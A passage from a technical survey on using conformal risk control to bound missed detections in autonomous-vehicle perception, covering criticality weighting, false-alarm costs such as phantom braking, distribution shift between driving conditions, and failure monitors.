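$$\ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \max\{0,\ \ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\}.$$

A collision has a loss of 60, and stopping has a loss of 6 when the road ahead is clear. Suppose the set contains only the state in which all three regions are clear. Driving on then has a loss of 0 if the set is right and 60 if someone is ahead. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, the value of driving on at $\alpha = 5\%$ is 5% of 60, or 3, which is less than the 6 for stopping, so the vehicle drives on. Above $\alpha = 10\%$, it stops. Under a rule that uses only the states in the set, the vehicle would drive on at any error rate. With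 the same standard prediction sets, Wang and Dobriban's rule had a lower average loss than the simpler rule once $\alpha$ reached 3%.

This design helps with missed detections because its label leaves out distant parked cars, and its guarantee covers objects that the detector never proposes. The set can include "occupied ahead" even if the detector reports nothing. But the design also causes needless stops, and the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no question, so adding traffic lights and lane positions would soon make the label unwieldy.

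The rule can also underestimate the expected loss from driving on. It assumes that the set is wrong at most 5% of the time in every kind of frame, but calibration ensures this only on average across all frames. Suppose the set contains only "all clear" in a fifth of frames, and the 5% of frames where it is wrong are all among these, each with a person ahead. The set is then wrong in a quarter of the "all clear" frames, so driving on in them has an average loss of 15, rather than the 3 the rule assumes. The vehicle should stop, but under the rule it drives on.

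### Putting a criticality weight into the loss

Conformal risk control can handle criticality too, because it only requires a bounded loss that never rises as the threshold falls. Give each labelled object $j$ in frame $i$ a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, fixed before calibration. The objects can include traffic lights and stretches of lane line. One suitable loss is the highest weight among the objects that the system misses at setting $t$:

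$$L_i(t) = \max\{\, w_{ij} : \text{the system misses object } j \text{ at setting } t \,\},$$

or zero if it misses nothing. Moving along a path of ever lower thresholds only removes objects from this list, so the loss never rises. The usual rule with $B = 1$ then keeps the expected loss within the budget $\alpha$, provided that the most permissive setting does so in every frame.

Using the highest weight among the missed objects works better than using the missed share of the total weight. Suppose a child in the lane has a weight of 1, a car ahead 0.6 and a distant parked car 0.02.

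| What the system misses | Share of objects | Share of weight | Highest missed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child, out of all three | 0.33 | 0.62 | 1 |
| The car ahead, out of all three | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| The parked car, out of all three | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The parked car, alone in its frame | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

When the parked car is alone, dividing by the total weight makes it as important as the child.

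A bound on the highest missed weight also limits serious misses directly. If a frame contains a miss with a weight of at least $c$, its loss is at least $c$, so

$$P(\text{a miss of weight } c \text{ or more}) \le \frac{\alpha}{c}.$$

With a budget of 0.1%, for example, the system misses something with a weight of 0.5 or more in at most 0.2% of frames.

Weights could also make some budgets attainable that no threshold could meet before. Taylor and colleagues' detector proposed no matching box for at least 11% of objects. If those objects each had a weight of 0.02, they could never raise a frame's loss above 0.02. Bao and colleagues in effect gave very small objects a weight of zero by leaving them out. But a developer can't assume that hard-to-detect objects are harmless, because the car that Kaul and colleagues' example system missed for 38 frames was directly ahead.

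### Where the weights come from

The weights depend on how the vehicle drives. In the 16-second miss on Argoverse 2, the required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because the recorded vehicle slowed and stopped behind the car. An automated vehicle that did not see the car might have kept its speed and needed to brake much harder. Weights from recorded driving can therefore be too low for the objects the original driver reacted to.

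Computing the weights from the vehicle's own plan creates a different problem, because the plan depends on what the system detects. A lower threshold might add a phantom obstacle, and the planner might swerve around it towards a cyclist whom the detector still misses. The cyclist's weight then rises as the threshold falls, and the guarantee no longer holds. The score by Gamerdinger and colleagues can also get worse when the system detects more. It adds a small bonus when a missed object is in a neighbouring lane and the vehicle has detected its own lane correctly, so detecting a harmless object there can remove the bonus. A developer can compute the weights once, from the plan the vehicle would make with perfect perception, or use Learn then Test, which allows losses to rise as the threshold falls.

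The weights can also be wrong. About 90% of the missed cars that Kaul and colleagues scored as critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. Their collision check tests whether two vehicles could collide if each accelerated or turned within normal limits, and it ignores lanes and roads. A stricter check that uses a single predicted path for each vehicle reduced the scored misses from 12,446 to 303 and the critical ones from 2,946 to 47, but it can exclude a car that is about to turn into the lane.

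Two sensible measures can also rate the same miss differently. For the car the system missed for 38 frames, the braking measure reached its maximum of 10 m/s², while the steering measure was about 0.5 m/s², which counts as safe. A gentle lane change would have avoided the car, but only if the next lane was free.

A minimum weight limits the damage from such mistakes. If no object weighs less than 0.05, any frame with a miss has a loss of at least 0.05, so the any-miss rate is at most twenty times the budget, however wrong the weights are. A higher minimum gives more protection but makes misses of the parked cars count for more.

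The rarity of hazardous misses is a harder problem, because most calibration frames contain nothing dangerous to miss. The monitor benchmark by Salvi and colleagues implies that their detector missed something in 40% to 47% of test frames but made a hazardous miss in only about 0.5%, or roughly a dozen of 2,300 frames.

Weighting misses this way requires a smaller budget. If 1% of frames contain a dangerous object and only those objects have weight, a 1% budget lets the detector miss every one of them. To limit misses to 5% of them, the developer needs a budget of 0.05%. With 10,000 calibration frames, about 100 of which contain a dangerous object, the rule then allows $0.0005 \times 10{,}001 - 1$, or four misses. Calibrating on those 100 frames alone with a 5% budget also allows four, so the other 9,900 frames contribute almost nothing.

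## What a low miss rate costs in false alarms

All five approaches reduce misses by lowering thresholds, but they differ in which tasks get the extra false alarms. A joint limit on misses is practical only if the vehicle can tolerate the total number of false alarms.

### The price of a miss budget in bad weather

The clearest figures for driving cover a single task. Taylor and colleagues ran the unmodified YOLOv8x detector on DAWN and BDD100K, using conformal risk control to set thresholds with a 20% limit on missed objects.

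| Images and threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN, a separate threshold for fog, rain, snow and sand | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| DAWN fog, one threshold for all weather | 25.1% | – |
| BDD100K at night, threshold from clear days | 28% to 36% | – |
| BDD100K at night, a separate threshold for each condition | within the 20% budget | 43 to 117 |

The single DAWN threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 random splits, so the failure was not bad luck.

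At 117 false alarms per image, the threshold hardly filters anything. On BDD100K training frames, the detector proposed about 153 candidate boxes per frame, and a vehicle using this threshold would probably act on most of them. There are so many false alarms partly because the allowed miss rate of 20% is close to the lowest the detector can reach. It proposes no box for 11% to 18% of objects, so in the worst case the threshold can discard only another 2% of objects.

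Suppose a night frame contains ten objects, and lowering the threshold cuts the miss rate from 36% to 20% while adding 100 false alarms. The vehicle then finds 1.6 more objects, with about 60 added false alarms for each. The last objects found as the threshold falls add more false alarms than this average, because the lowest-scoring candidates are the least likely to be real.

The number of false alarms also depends on which objects the detector must find. Taylor and colleagues report that the lung-nodule detector mentioned earlier needed 2.25 false positives per scan when at least three radiologists had marked each nodule, but 118 on a set where few of them agreed. A driving developer who requires detection of every doubtful object that an annotator labelled as a car should expect a similar increase.

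### Setting the price instead of the budget

With a fixed miss budget, the developer has to accept however many false alarms result. Taylor and colleagues propose the reverse. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and the software minimises

$$C = \lambda M + F,$$

where $M$ is the number of missed objects and $F$ the number of false alarms.

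If a box has probability $p$ of being a real object, keeping it adds $1-p$ false alarms on average, while discarding it adds an expected cost of $\lambda p$ in misses. The vehicle should therefore keep the box when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 10$ the cutoff is 9.1%, so a box with a 15% chance of being real is kept and one with a 5% chance is discarded.

A raw confidence score is not such a probability, so Taylor and colleagues estimate $p$ with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The trees use 68 features of each box, including its size, its class scores, its overlap with stronger boxes and signals from inside the detector. They were fitted on 21,831 BDD100K training frames. A simpler option is to keep one score threshold and set it to the value with the lowest total cost for the chosen $\lambda$.

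In this setting, choosing the threshold with the best F1 score corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.8, so a developer who does this treats a missed pedestrian as no worse than two false alarms. Choosing the threshold with the best F2 score, which gives more weight to recall, corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 6.2. Both values are far below the 60 in the hypothetical night frame.

On BDD100K validation frames, the estimated probabilities were off by an average of 0.11 percentage points. They were less accurate in DAWN's fog, where 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cutoff were real. That is about five false alarms per real object, fewer than the ten the developer had agreed to accept, so the rule discards too many boxes in fog.

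Meeting the miss budget required a separate threshold for each kind of weather, but at the same $\lambda$ these thresholds produced only 0.98 to 1.03 times as many false alarms as one threshold for all conditions. A fixed $\lambda$ already sets the same trade-off between false alarms and misses in every condition, as the optimality condition for a search requires. Holding night to the same miss rate as day means accepting more false alarms for each miss avoided at night. A limit for each condition is therefore a safety requirement that adds false alarms, and developers shouldn't expect it to make the detector more efficient.

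Adjusting the threshold for each image did not help either. Choosing the best threshold for each image in hindsight would reduce false alarms, but 87% to 91% of that reduction on BDD100K was due to chance. Every attempt to predict the best threshold from the image failed the criteria Taylor and colleagues had set in advance.

Choosing $\lambda$ does not guarantee a limit on the miss rate, so Taylor and colleagues plan to restore the guarantee by applying conformal risk control to $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ never removes boxes, so the usual rule can find the smallest setting $\hat\lambda$ that meets the miss-rate budget in each kind of weather. The vehicle would use the higher of $\hat\lambda$ and the developer's own setting. When they published in November 2026, they had yet to carry out this step, the full evaluation, or the tests of which parts of the method matter. The evaluation is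 meant to compare the cost of the box-by-box rule with that of a single threshold for $\lambda$ from 1 to 100.

The guarantee may again determine the number of false alarms. If keeping the miss rate within 20% at night requires a $\hat\lambda$ far above the developer's setting, the vehicle has to use $\hat\lambda$ and accept the false alarms. The probabilities would at least make it possible to calculate the expected number of false alarms in a frame without labels, by adding up $1-p$ over the boxes that the vehicle keeps. The expected number of misses can't be calculated without labels.

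### An earlier method: a budget for either kind of error

Setting a limit on false detections instead of missed ones is an older idea. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, filter a detector's output by its estimated uncertainty about each box's class and position. The developer can fix the share of correct detections to keep, and the method then removes as many false ones as possible, or fix the share of false detections to remove, and the method then keeps as many correct ones as possible.

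While keeping 95% of correct detections, the filter removed about 72% of false detections on KITTI, 38% on BDD100K and 46% on CODA, a collection of unusual driving scenes. When it kept 98%, it removed roughly half as many false detections.

These percentages overstate how useful the filter is for a safety-critical task. On KITTI, the detector produced only about two false detections for every 100 correct ones. Removing 72% of the false detections while losing 5% of the correct ones means losing about 3.5 real objects for each false alarm avoided, which makes sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. On BDD100K, the detector produced about 31 false detections for every 100 correct ones, so the filter removed at least two false detections for each real object lost. Even that ratio is too low for pedestrians if a miss matters more than a handful of false alarms.

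The 5% is also a share of correct detections, not of all objects. If a detector finds 80% of objects and the filter keeps 95% of those, the miss rate rises from 20% to 24%. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues choose the threshold from validation data without correcting for sampling error, so the share of correct detections discarded is not guaranteed to stay within 5% on new frames. Learn then Test provides that guarantee and can limit both kinds of error at once.

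### Training the network for its threshold

A filter can only select from the outputs that a network already produces. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, instead train the network to produce fewer false alarms at the threshold that the miss budget will require. Each training step works as follows:

1. Split a batch of labelled images in half.
2. Use one half to find the threshold that conformal risk control would choose.
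3. Measure the false positives at that threshold on the other half.
4. Adjust the network to reduce them, allowing for the fact that the adjustment also moves the threshold.

Step 4 is feasible even though the threshold comes from a search rather than a smooth formula, because the selected threshold equals the score of one particular pixel. A small change in the network therefore changes the threshold by as much as it changes that pixel's score. After training, the developer calibrates on fresh images, and the guarantee holds as it does for any other network.

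Yeh and colleagues tested this on polyp images from four public collections, with limits of 1%, 5% and 10% on missed polyp pixels. All the networks met the limits. At the 1% limit, however, networks with ordinary training marked up to 80% of healthy pixels as polyp, which makes the output nearly useless. Their method reduced the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit. Even the larger reduction, applied to the worst case, would leave around 40% of healthy pixels marked.

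No one appears to have tested this on driving. It should suit lane lines and drivable area, where the network scores every pixel, as in the polyp test. Object detection is harder because an object without a matching box has no score to raise. The detector's ordinary training would still have to produce that box. With a shared encoder, training one task this way could also worsen another. Training for the combined loss along a path of thresholds could avoid part of this problem, because a single score in one task would again determine the selected position.

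The method can also limit the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 10% of frames. Yeh and colleagues tested this on battery trading, where training with the limit improved average results by 7.2% to 22.6% over adding it after training. In perception, the limit would prevent many nearly perfect frames from offsetting a few in which the vehicle misses almost everything.

### What false alarms do to a vehicle

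A false alarm matters if it makes the vehicle brake or swerve. At 10 frames a second, 117 false alarms per frame add up to 4.2 million an hour, and 1.6 per frame to about 58,000. If one in a million made the vehicle brake, it would brake needlessly about four times an hour at the higher rate and once every 17 hours at the lower rate.

A false alarm can make a car brake for no reason, which drivers call phantom braking. In June 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation that covered 695,000 Tesla cars and about 25,900 reports. According to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the hazard low, though it did not rule out a defect. Drivers usually pressed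 the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody can do in a driverless car.

Trucks have fared worse, with 347 reports of possible false emergency braking among about 250,000 Daimler trucks, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). Of those reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were brief and reduced speed by only 5 mph. NHTSA asked the company for more information in April 2026 (*Information Request ID EA25006-01*, 2026) and later extended the deadline for some answers to July (NHTSA, 2026).

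The two cases suggest that the consequences of a false alarm depend on the vehicle, how hard it brakes and whether a driver can intervene. Neither gives a crash rate per false alarm, because owners probably report crashes far more often than brief slowdowns.

Robotaxis have also caused crashes by braking needlessly, but rarely because of a phantom object alone. NHTSA found in *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes involving hard braking, four of them with injuries. In its recall, Cruise attributed the braking to wrong predictions about road users following closely behind, less precise sensing at close range, and mistaken reactions to a perceived risk ahead. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions, three with injuries, after braking too cautiously or wrongly predicting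 a crash. A higher detection threshold would not have corrected the wrong predictions in either company's vehicles.

False alarms therefore carry a safety risk too, and $\lambda$ should reflect it. If a miss leads to a crash once in 100,000 times, a false alarm does so once in 10 million, and the crashes are equally severe, $\lambda$ should be 100. Accepting 60 false alarms to avoid one miss is then worthwhile. If false alarms are ten times as dangerous as that, $\lambda$ should be 10, and the same trade makes the vehicle less safe. The case for or against strict miss budgets depends largely on the ratio of these two crash risks, which none of these studies measured.

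Regulators face the same trade-off in ordinary cars. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to delay a stricter braking standard for major carmakers until September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and its risks. A safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New* (Perez, 2026) called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

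### What tracking and sensor fusion can remove

Some false detections never cause braking, because a tracker can wait until an object has appeared in, say, three successive frames before reporting it to the planner. If a false alarm appears at a given spot with a probability of 10% in each frame, independently of the other frames, the probability that it appears in any given three successive frames is 0.1%.

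Some false alarms, however, persist from frame to frame. DTNA's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025), a customer letter from Daimler's North American truck company, warns that trucks may detect a hazard and brake at an overpass near Louisville, but only on the southbound side. A tracker that waits for three frames would not help, because the same feature of the road can trigger the detector in every frame.

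Waiting for three consecutive detections also adds misses. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, and the misses are independent, it detects that pedestrian in three given consecutive frames only 51% of the time. Even when it does, the planner receives the detection two frames later than it could have.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from different sensors, has a similar trade-off. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of objects and each produce a false alarm in 4% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If the vehicle reacts only when both sensors report an object, false alarms fall to 0.16%, but misses rise to 9.75%. If it reacts when either sensor does, misses fall to 0.25%, but false alarms rise to 7.8%. Real systems usually weigh the evidence more finely than these two rules do, and they benefit most when the sensors make different mistakes.

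The Tesla investigation provides weak field evidence for fusion. NHTSA noted that some behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, but complaints also followed news coverage and the opening of the investigation. In early 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the braking, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, so the software was probably part of the problem too.

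A guarantee on the detector's miss rate does not cover objects that a later filter removes, so for a safety case the developer has to measure misses both before and after tracking and fusion. Counting the detector's false alarms before these steps overstates how many a low miss rate adds to the final output.

### Which task should absorb a tighter limit

With several tasks, the developer can choose which ones will produce more false alarms in exchange for a lower combined miss rate. In a hypothetical example, a pedestrian detector never proposes 2% of pedestrians, and at a miss rate of $m$ it produces $0.04/(m-0.02)$ false alarms per frame. The traffic-light and lane tasks are easier and produce $0.01/m$ each. All three tasks start with a miss rate of 4%, and the safety case then requires the sum of their miss rates to fall from 12% to 9%.

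| Setting | Pedestrians | Traffic lights | Lane lines | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, sum of 12% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 2.50 |
| Every task tightened equally | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4.67 |
| Only the easy tasks tightened | 4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.80 |
| Pedestrians tightened most | 2.5% | 3.25% | 3.25% | 8.62 |
| Fewest false alarms for a sum of 9% | 5.5% | 1.75% | 1.75% | 2.29 |

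Tightening every task adds 2.17 false alarms per frame, about seven times as many as tightening only the easy tasks. Nearly all the difference comes from the pedestrian detector, which is close to its limit, as Taylor and colleagues' detector was at night. The last setting produces fewer false alarms than the starting point, although its miss-rate limit is stricter.

But the settings with fewer false alarms don't protect pedestrians any better. In the third row, the vehicle still misses 4% of them, and in the last row it misses more than before. A supporter of separate limits can fairly object that the developer has met the joint limit by improving the tasks that needed it least. A supporter of a joint limit can reply that if a 4% miss rate for pedestrians is acceptable under the safety case, the second row adds false alarms that no requirement justifies. The pedestrian limit is therefore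 the more important decision. Once the developer fixes it at 3%, equal tightening meets the total with the fewest false alarms in this example, so using a joint limit doesn't reduce them further.

Criticality weights could also reduce the number of false alarms that come with a low miss rate, if most of the pedestrians the detector never proposes are far from the road and so have little weight.

The table also gives all false alarms equal weight, although their effects differ. A phantom pedestrian may cause hard braking, a phantom red light may stop the vehicle at a green one, and a false lane line may pull it sideways. The units differ too, because lane errors are counted in pixels and object errors in boxes. In the BDD100K lane test described at the start, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.40 added between three and four false pixels for every lane pixel recovered. That ratio is far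 lower than 60 phantom boxes per recovered object, but a few false pixels along a kerb could matter more than many false boxes in a car park.

Researchers could measure much of this with existing datasets. They could run a detector and a lane network on the same BDD100K frames, separately by day and night, and replace the invented curves above with each task's measured misses and false alarms at every threshold. They would then need to run the outputs at several settings through a tracker and a planner in simulation, and count collisions as well as needless braking and steering per hour. If tracking removes nearly all the extra phantom pedestrians, a developer can tighten the miss limit on every task. If many persist, as at the Kentucky overpass, a strict pedestrian limit will require a better detector.

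## Whether the bound survives a change of conditions, and how much data it needs

The bounds described so far, for one task or several, apply to new frames that resemble the calibration frames. They assume that frames are exchangeable or independent, which is rarely true of driving data, so a developer needs separate evidence that a threshold still limits misses when conditions change.

### How driving breaks exchangeability

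A weather condition lasts for minutes or hours and, as Taylor and colleagues note, may be rare in the calibration data. A car in fog records thousands of foggy frames in a row, unlike a random draw from the calibration set. Suppose a system fails in 3% of dry frames and 20% of rainy ones. If 10% of frames are rainy, its any-miss rate is 4.7%, within a 6% budget. In a wet month when 60% of frames are rainy, the rate rises to 13.2%, even though the failure rate in each kind of weather hasn't changed.

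Taylor and colleagues cite a general limit on how much the expected loss can rise when conditions change. In its simplest form, the increase is at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability between the old and new conditions. Here the share of rainy frames rises from 10% to 60%, so the distance is 0.5, and the result guarantees only that the any-miss rate stays below 56%.

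Frames from one recording also resemble each other. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) gives the example of students from many classes. Students in the same class may have more in common than students from different classes, so a pooled list of students isn't exchangeable even if the classes are. In driving data, the recordings correspond to the classes and the frames to the students.

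Location matters most for lane lines, because they don't move. According to *StreamMapNet* (2023), more than 85% of the locations in the nuScenes validation set also appear in its training set, and the overlap in Argoverse 2 is 54%. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) explains that both datasets separate their sets by time but not by location. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that road-mapping networks do significantly worse when the sets cover different places. The overlap is realistic for a robotaxi that will drive only on streets it was trained on, but a lane threshold calibrated on familiar streets is probably too strict for a car sold across a continent.

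A joint bound can also fail when conditions change because it depends on how often the tasks fail together. In the earlier example, a 6% limit let three tasks fail in 4% of frames each because three quarters of their failures coincided. If the tasks still fail in 4% of frames each in another city, but independently, the any-miss rate rises to 11.5%. Dividing the budget into 2% shares is less efficient because it allows for the case where no failures coincide. For the same reason, it keeps the any-miss rate within 6% however the failures overlap, as long as each task stays within its share.

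### Testing a threshold in another condition

Patel and Jung published the most direct test of a transferred threshold in October 2026. They limit the average share of a frame's accepted detections that are wrong, rather than misses, but the test design works for either error.

Their applicability test starts from a threshold that Learn then Test has selected in one condition, such as near distance. They apply that threshold, unchanged, to separate data from another condition, such as far distance, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the error rate there. There are three outcomes:

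- The limit is applicable if the whole interval lies at or below it.
- It is not applicable if the whole interval lies above it.
- Its applicability is not determined if the interval contains it.

With independent data, a given test wrongly returns "applicable" or "not applicable" at most 2.5% of the time. If the outcome is undetermined, the developer has to record more data and treat the condition as unverified in the meantime. If the limit is not applicable, the developer can, for example, set a new threshold for that condition or ban driving in it.

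The detector was an ensemble of four networks that used PointPillars, a common lidar design, and were trained from different random starting points. It reported a car only if at least three networks did. Patel and Jung tried two measures of uncertainty, one based on how much the networks' boxes disagree and the other on how low their confidence is. They compared near with far distance, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes, each with its own trained ensemble. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance and added exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

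With every frame counted as independent evidence, 168 of 240 tests were conclusive. At the 10% limit, thresholds set at near distance failed at far distance, and those set in clear weather failed in rain, for at least one uncertainty measure and on at least four of five random splits of the data. Thresholds transferred in the opposite directions passed. At 1%, only the box-disagreement threshold transferred from nuScenes to KITTI failed on all five splits. At 0.1% and 0.01%, no threshold could pass the initial selection.

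In rain, the share of wrong detections at the transferred threshold rose from 9% to 17%, because rain scenes contained more wrong detections and these were spread differently over the frames. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well the uncertainty separates right from wrong detections, did not reflect this problem. It went from 0.844 to 0.856.

Frames in one recording are dependent, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with whole recorded sequences as the units. Only 5 of the 240 tests were then conclusive, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit on nuScenes. A 1% limit needs 299 sequences to select a threshold and 368 more to test it, by the failure-free formula given earlier. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences and KITTI's has 45 drives, so neither is large enough to show that any target limit was met. Each part of the rain data had only 9 to 12 sequences,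 too few even for the 10% limit.

The true amount of evidence lies somewhere between the two counts. If each recording has $m$ frames and the errors of two frames in it have correlation $r$, then $n$ frames estimate an average about as precisely as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. The 6,019 nuScenes validation frames, about 40 per sequence, are worth roughly 1,200 independent frames if $r = 0.1$ and 290 if $r = 0.5$. Even the count of 150 sequences may be too generous, because some come from the same drive and share its weather.

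Not all of these results carry over to misses. Correct detections had lower uncertainty on KITTI than on nuScenes, so the threshold that let through too many wrong detections on KITTI probably also kept more of the real cars. A limit on misses might therefore have held after that transfer. The same reasons for caution still apply, since a threshold is a fixed number on a scale that can shift between conditions, and dependent frames are weak evidence about any error rate. BDD100K also provides direct evidence, as thresholds set on clear days led to more misses at night than the budget allowed.

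Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer also missed many objects, keeping at most 29% of the correct detections. On nuScenes, the ensemble had found only 40% of the annotated cars, so keeping 29% of those would leave the planner with about 12% of the cars. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second limit, on missed objects, which a developer would test in the same way.

### Calibrating by recording

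Developers can handle dependent frames by calibrating on whole recordings instead of individual frames. They average the loss over the frames of each recording and apply conformal risk control to these averages, which still never rise as the threshold falls. The guarantee then covers a random frame from a new recording. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* develops this idea for prediction sets, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends it. Both assume that new groups resemble the old ones.

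An expectation guarantee is weaker than the guarantee from the tests by Patel and Jung, but it needs far fewer recordings. With 150 recordings and a 6% budget, the average calibration loss may be up to 5.4%, and the smallest budget the rule can certify is 0.7%. With the same budget but only the 24 daytime rain sequences in the nuScenes validation set, the allowed average falls to 2.1%, and the smallest certifiable budget rises to 4%.

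### A threshold for each condition

Calibrating separately for each condition kept misses within the limit in Taylor and colleagues' tests. It also keeps the limit valid when the weather mix changes, because a system that meets the limit in rain and in dry weather meets it in any mixture of the two, provided that rain on the road resembles the recorded rain.

Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the ordinary rule, applied to one group at a time, bounds the expected loss in each. They also showed why small groups are a problem for any method of this kind. Suppose the system misses nothing in $n$ calibration frames from a group, and the rule picks a threshold other than the most permissive one. The rule would pick the same threshold if those frames came from a set of $n+1$ whose remaining frame is one the system fails on at that threshold. In random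 order, the hard frame is the new one with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 30 foggy frames, the expected loss can therefore reach $1/31$, or 3.2%. A 2% guarantee would require keeping every candidate box, collecting more foggy frames, or making an assumption that links fog to other conditions.

Groups quickly become small when conditions are combined. With $m$ yes-or-no conditions there are $2^m$ groups, so rain, night and motorway driving already give eight. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) counted a YOLOv12 detector's misses in each situation on the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K. The detector found 65% of people overall, but in fog at dawn or dusk it missed 17 of only 22. Even if those 22 were independent, its true detection rate in that group could be from about 8% to 45%. The images of foggy nights contained only one truck, which the detector missed.

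Aldirawi and Guo let the groups overlap instead. A developer calibrates one threshold on all rainy frames and another on all night frames, and on a rainy night the vehicle uses the lower of the two, which keeps both limits valid. In a simulation with 100 calibration examples and a 10% error limit, calibrating on eight separate cells produced answers averaging 6.3 of 8 possible labels, while calibrating on overlapping groups reduced the average to 4.6.

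But limits on two overlapping groups don't guarantee the same limit where they overlap. If rainy nights make up a tenth of rainy frames and a tenth of night frames, the system can fail in 60% of rainy-night frames and still meet a 6% limit on each group. A developer who considers rainy nights dangerous has to make them a separate group and record enough frames from them.

Another option is to pool sparse groups that have similar scores. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) clusters classes this way and calibrates each cluster. The guarantee holds for the cluster as a whole, and for each class in it only if the classes' scores have the same distribution. Pooling fog with heavy rain would reduce the number of recordings needed, but there may be too few fog recordings to show that the two conditions have similar scores.

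Separate thresholds also require the vehicle to recognise the condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images and could not isolate fog. A developer can define the groups by the estimator's output instead of the true weather, and the guarantee then holds on average across the frames labelled clear. But if 2% of frames are foggy and the estimator labels 30% of these as clear, the system could fail in every mislabelled frame and the clear group's failure rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points.

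With a common threshold low enough for every condition, a vehicle doesn't need a weather signal. But the hardest condition determines that threshold, so the vehicle would have to use its night-time threshold at noon and accept the extra false alarms. In Aldirawi and Guo's test on retinal images graded for disease, the sets of possible grades were 8% larger with a common threshold than with overlapping groups. When too few severe cases remained for calibration, a version of the common threshold returned nearly all five grades for every image.

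### Weighting the calibration frames

If only the mix of conditions has changed, a developer can reweight the calibration frames to match the new mix. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) states that this requires knowing how much more or less likely each frame is on the road than in the calibration data.

In the wet month above, each rainy frame gets a weight of 6 and each dry frame a weight of 0.44. The weighted failure rate is 13.2%, so the developer sees that the threshold is too strict. But weighting makes the estimate less precise. Out of 1,000 calibration frames, the 100 rainy ones carry 60% of the weight, and the whole set gives only about as much precision as 265 equally weighted frames.

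The method cannot help with a condition that is missing from the calibration data, such as snow, because weighting only changes how much the existing frames count. The right weights are also unknown for a change like "a different city". *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proposes weights that the user sets by judgement, for example favouring recent data. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed roughly on target. Taylor and colleagues point out that the guarantee for such weights contains a penalty whose size is unknown in practice, so a safety case could cite good results with this method but not a numerical limit.

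### Declining to drive on doubtful frames

A vehicle could also slow down, stop or hand over control when a monitor predicts that perception has missed something. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% of those in photographs the monitor accepted. On images with rain, snow or fog, it found 71.4% of people in the accepted images, so it still missed more than a quarter of them.

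Results on driving data are weaker. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes, using its internal activations over several frames. They looked for missed road users in a strip extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Their figures imply the following trade-off:

| Share of frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames the vehicle still accepts | Share of accepted frames with a miss |
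|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 72% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 45% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 21% | 3.6% |

The vehicle would have to reject more than half of all frames to bring the rate of frames with a miss below 6%. A planner could perhaps ignore brief alarms, but a car that has to slow down most of the time is hardly usable.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes two error rates for systems that can abstain. The first counts errors over all cases, treating abstentions as zero error, and the second counts errors only among the cases the system accepts. In the last row of the table, the first rate is 0.8% and the second is 3.6%. A safety case should use the second, because a system can make the first arbitrarily low by abstaining in almost every case.

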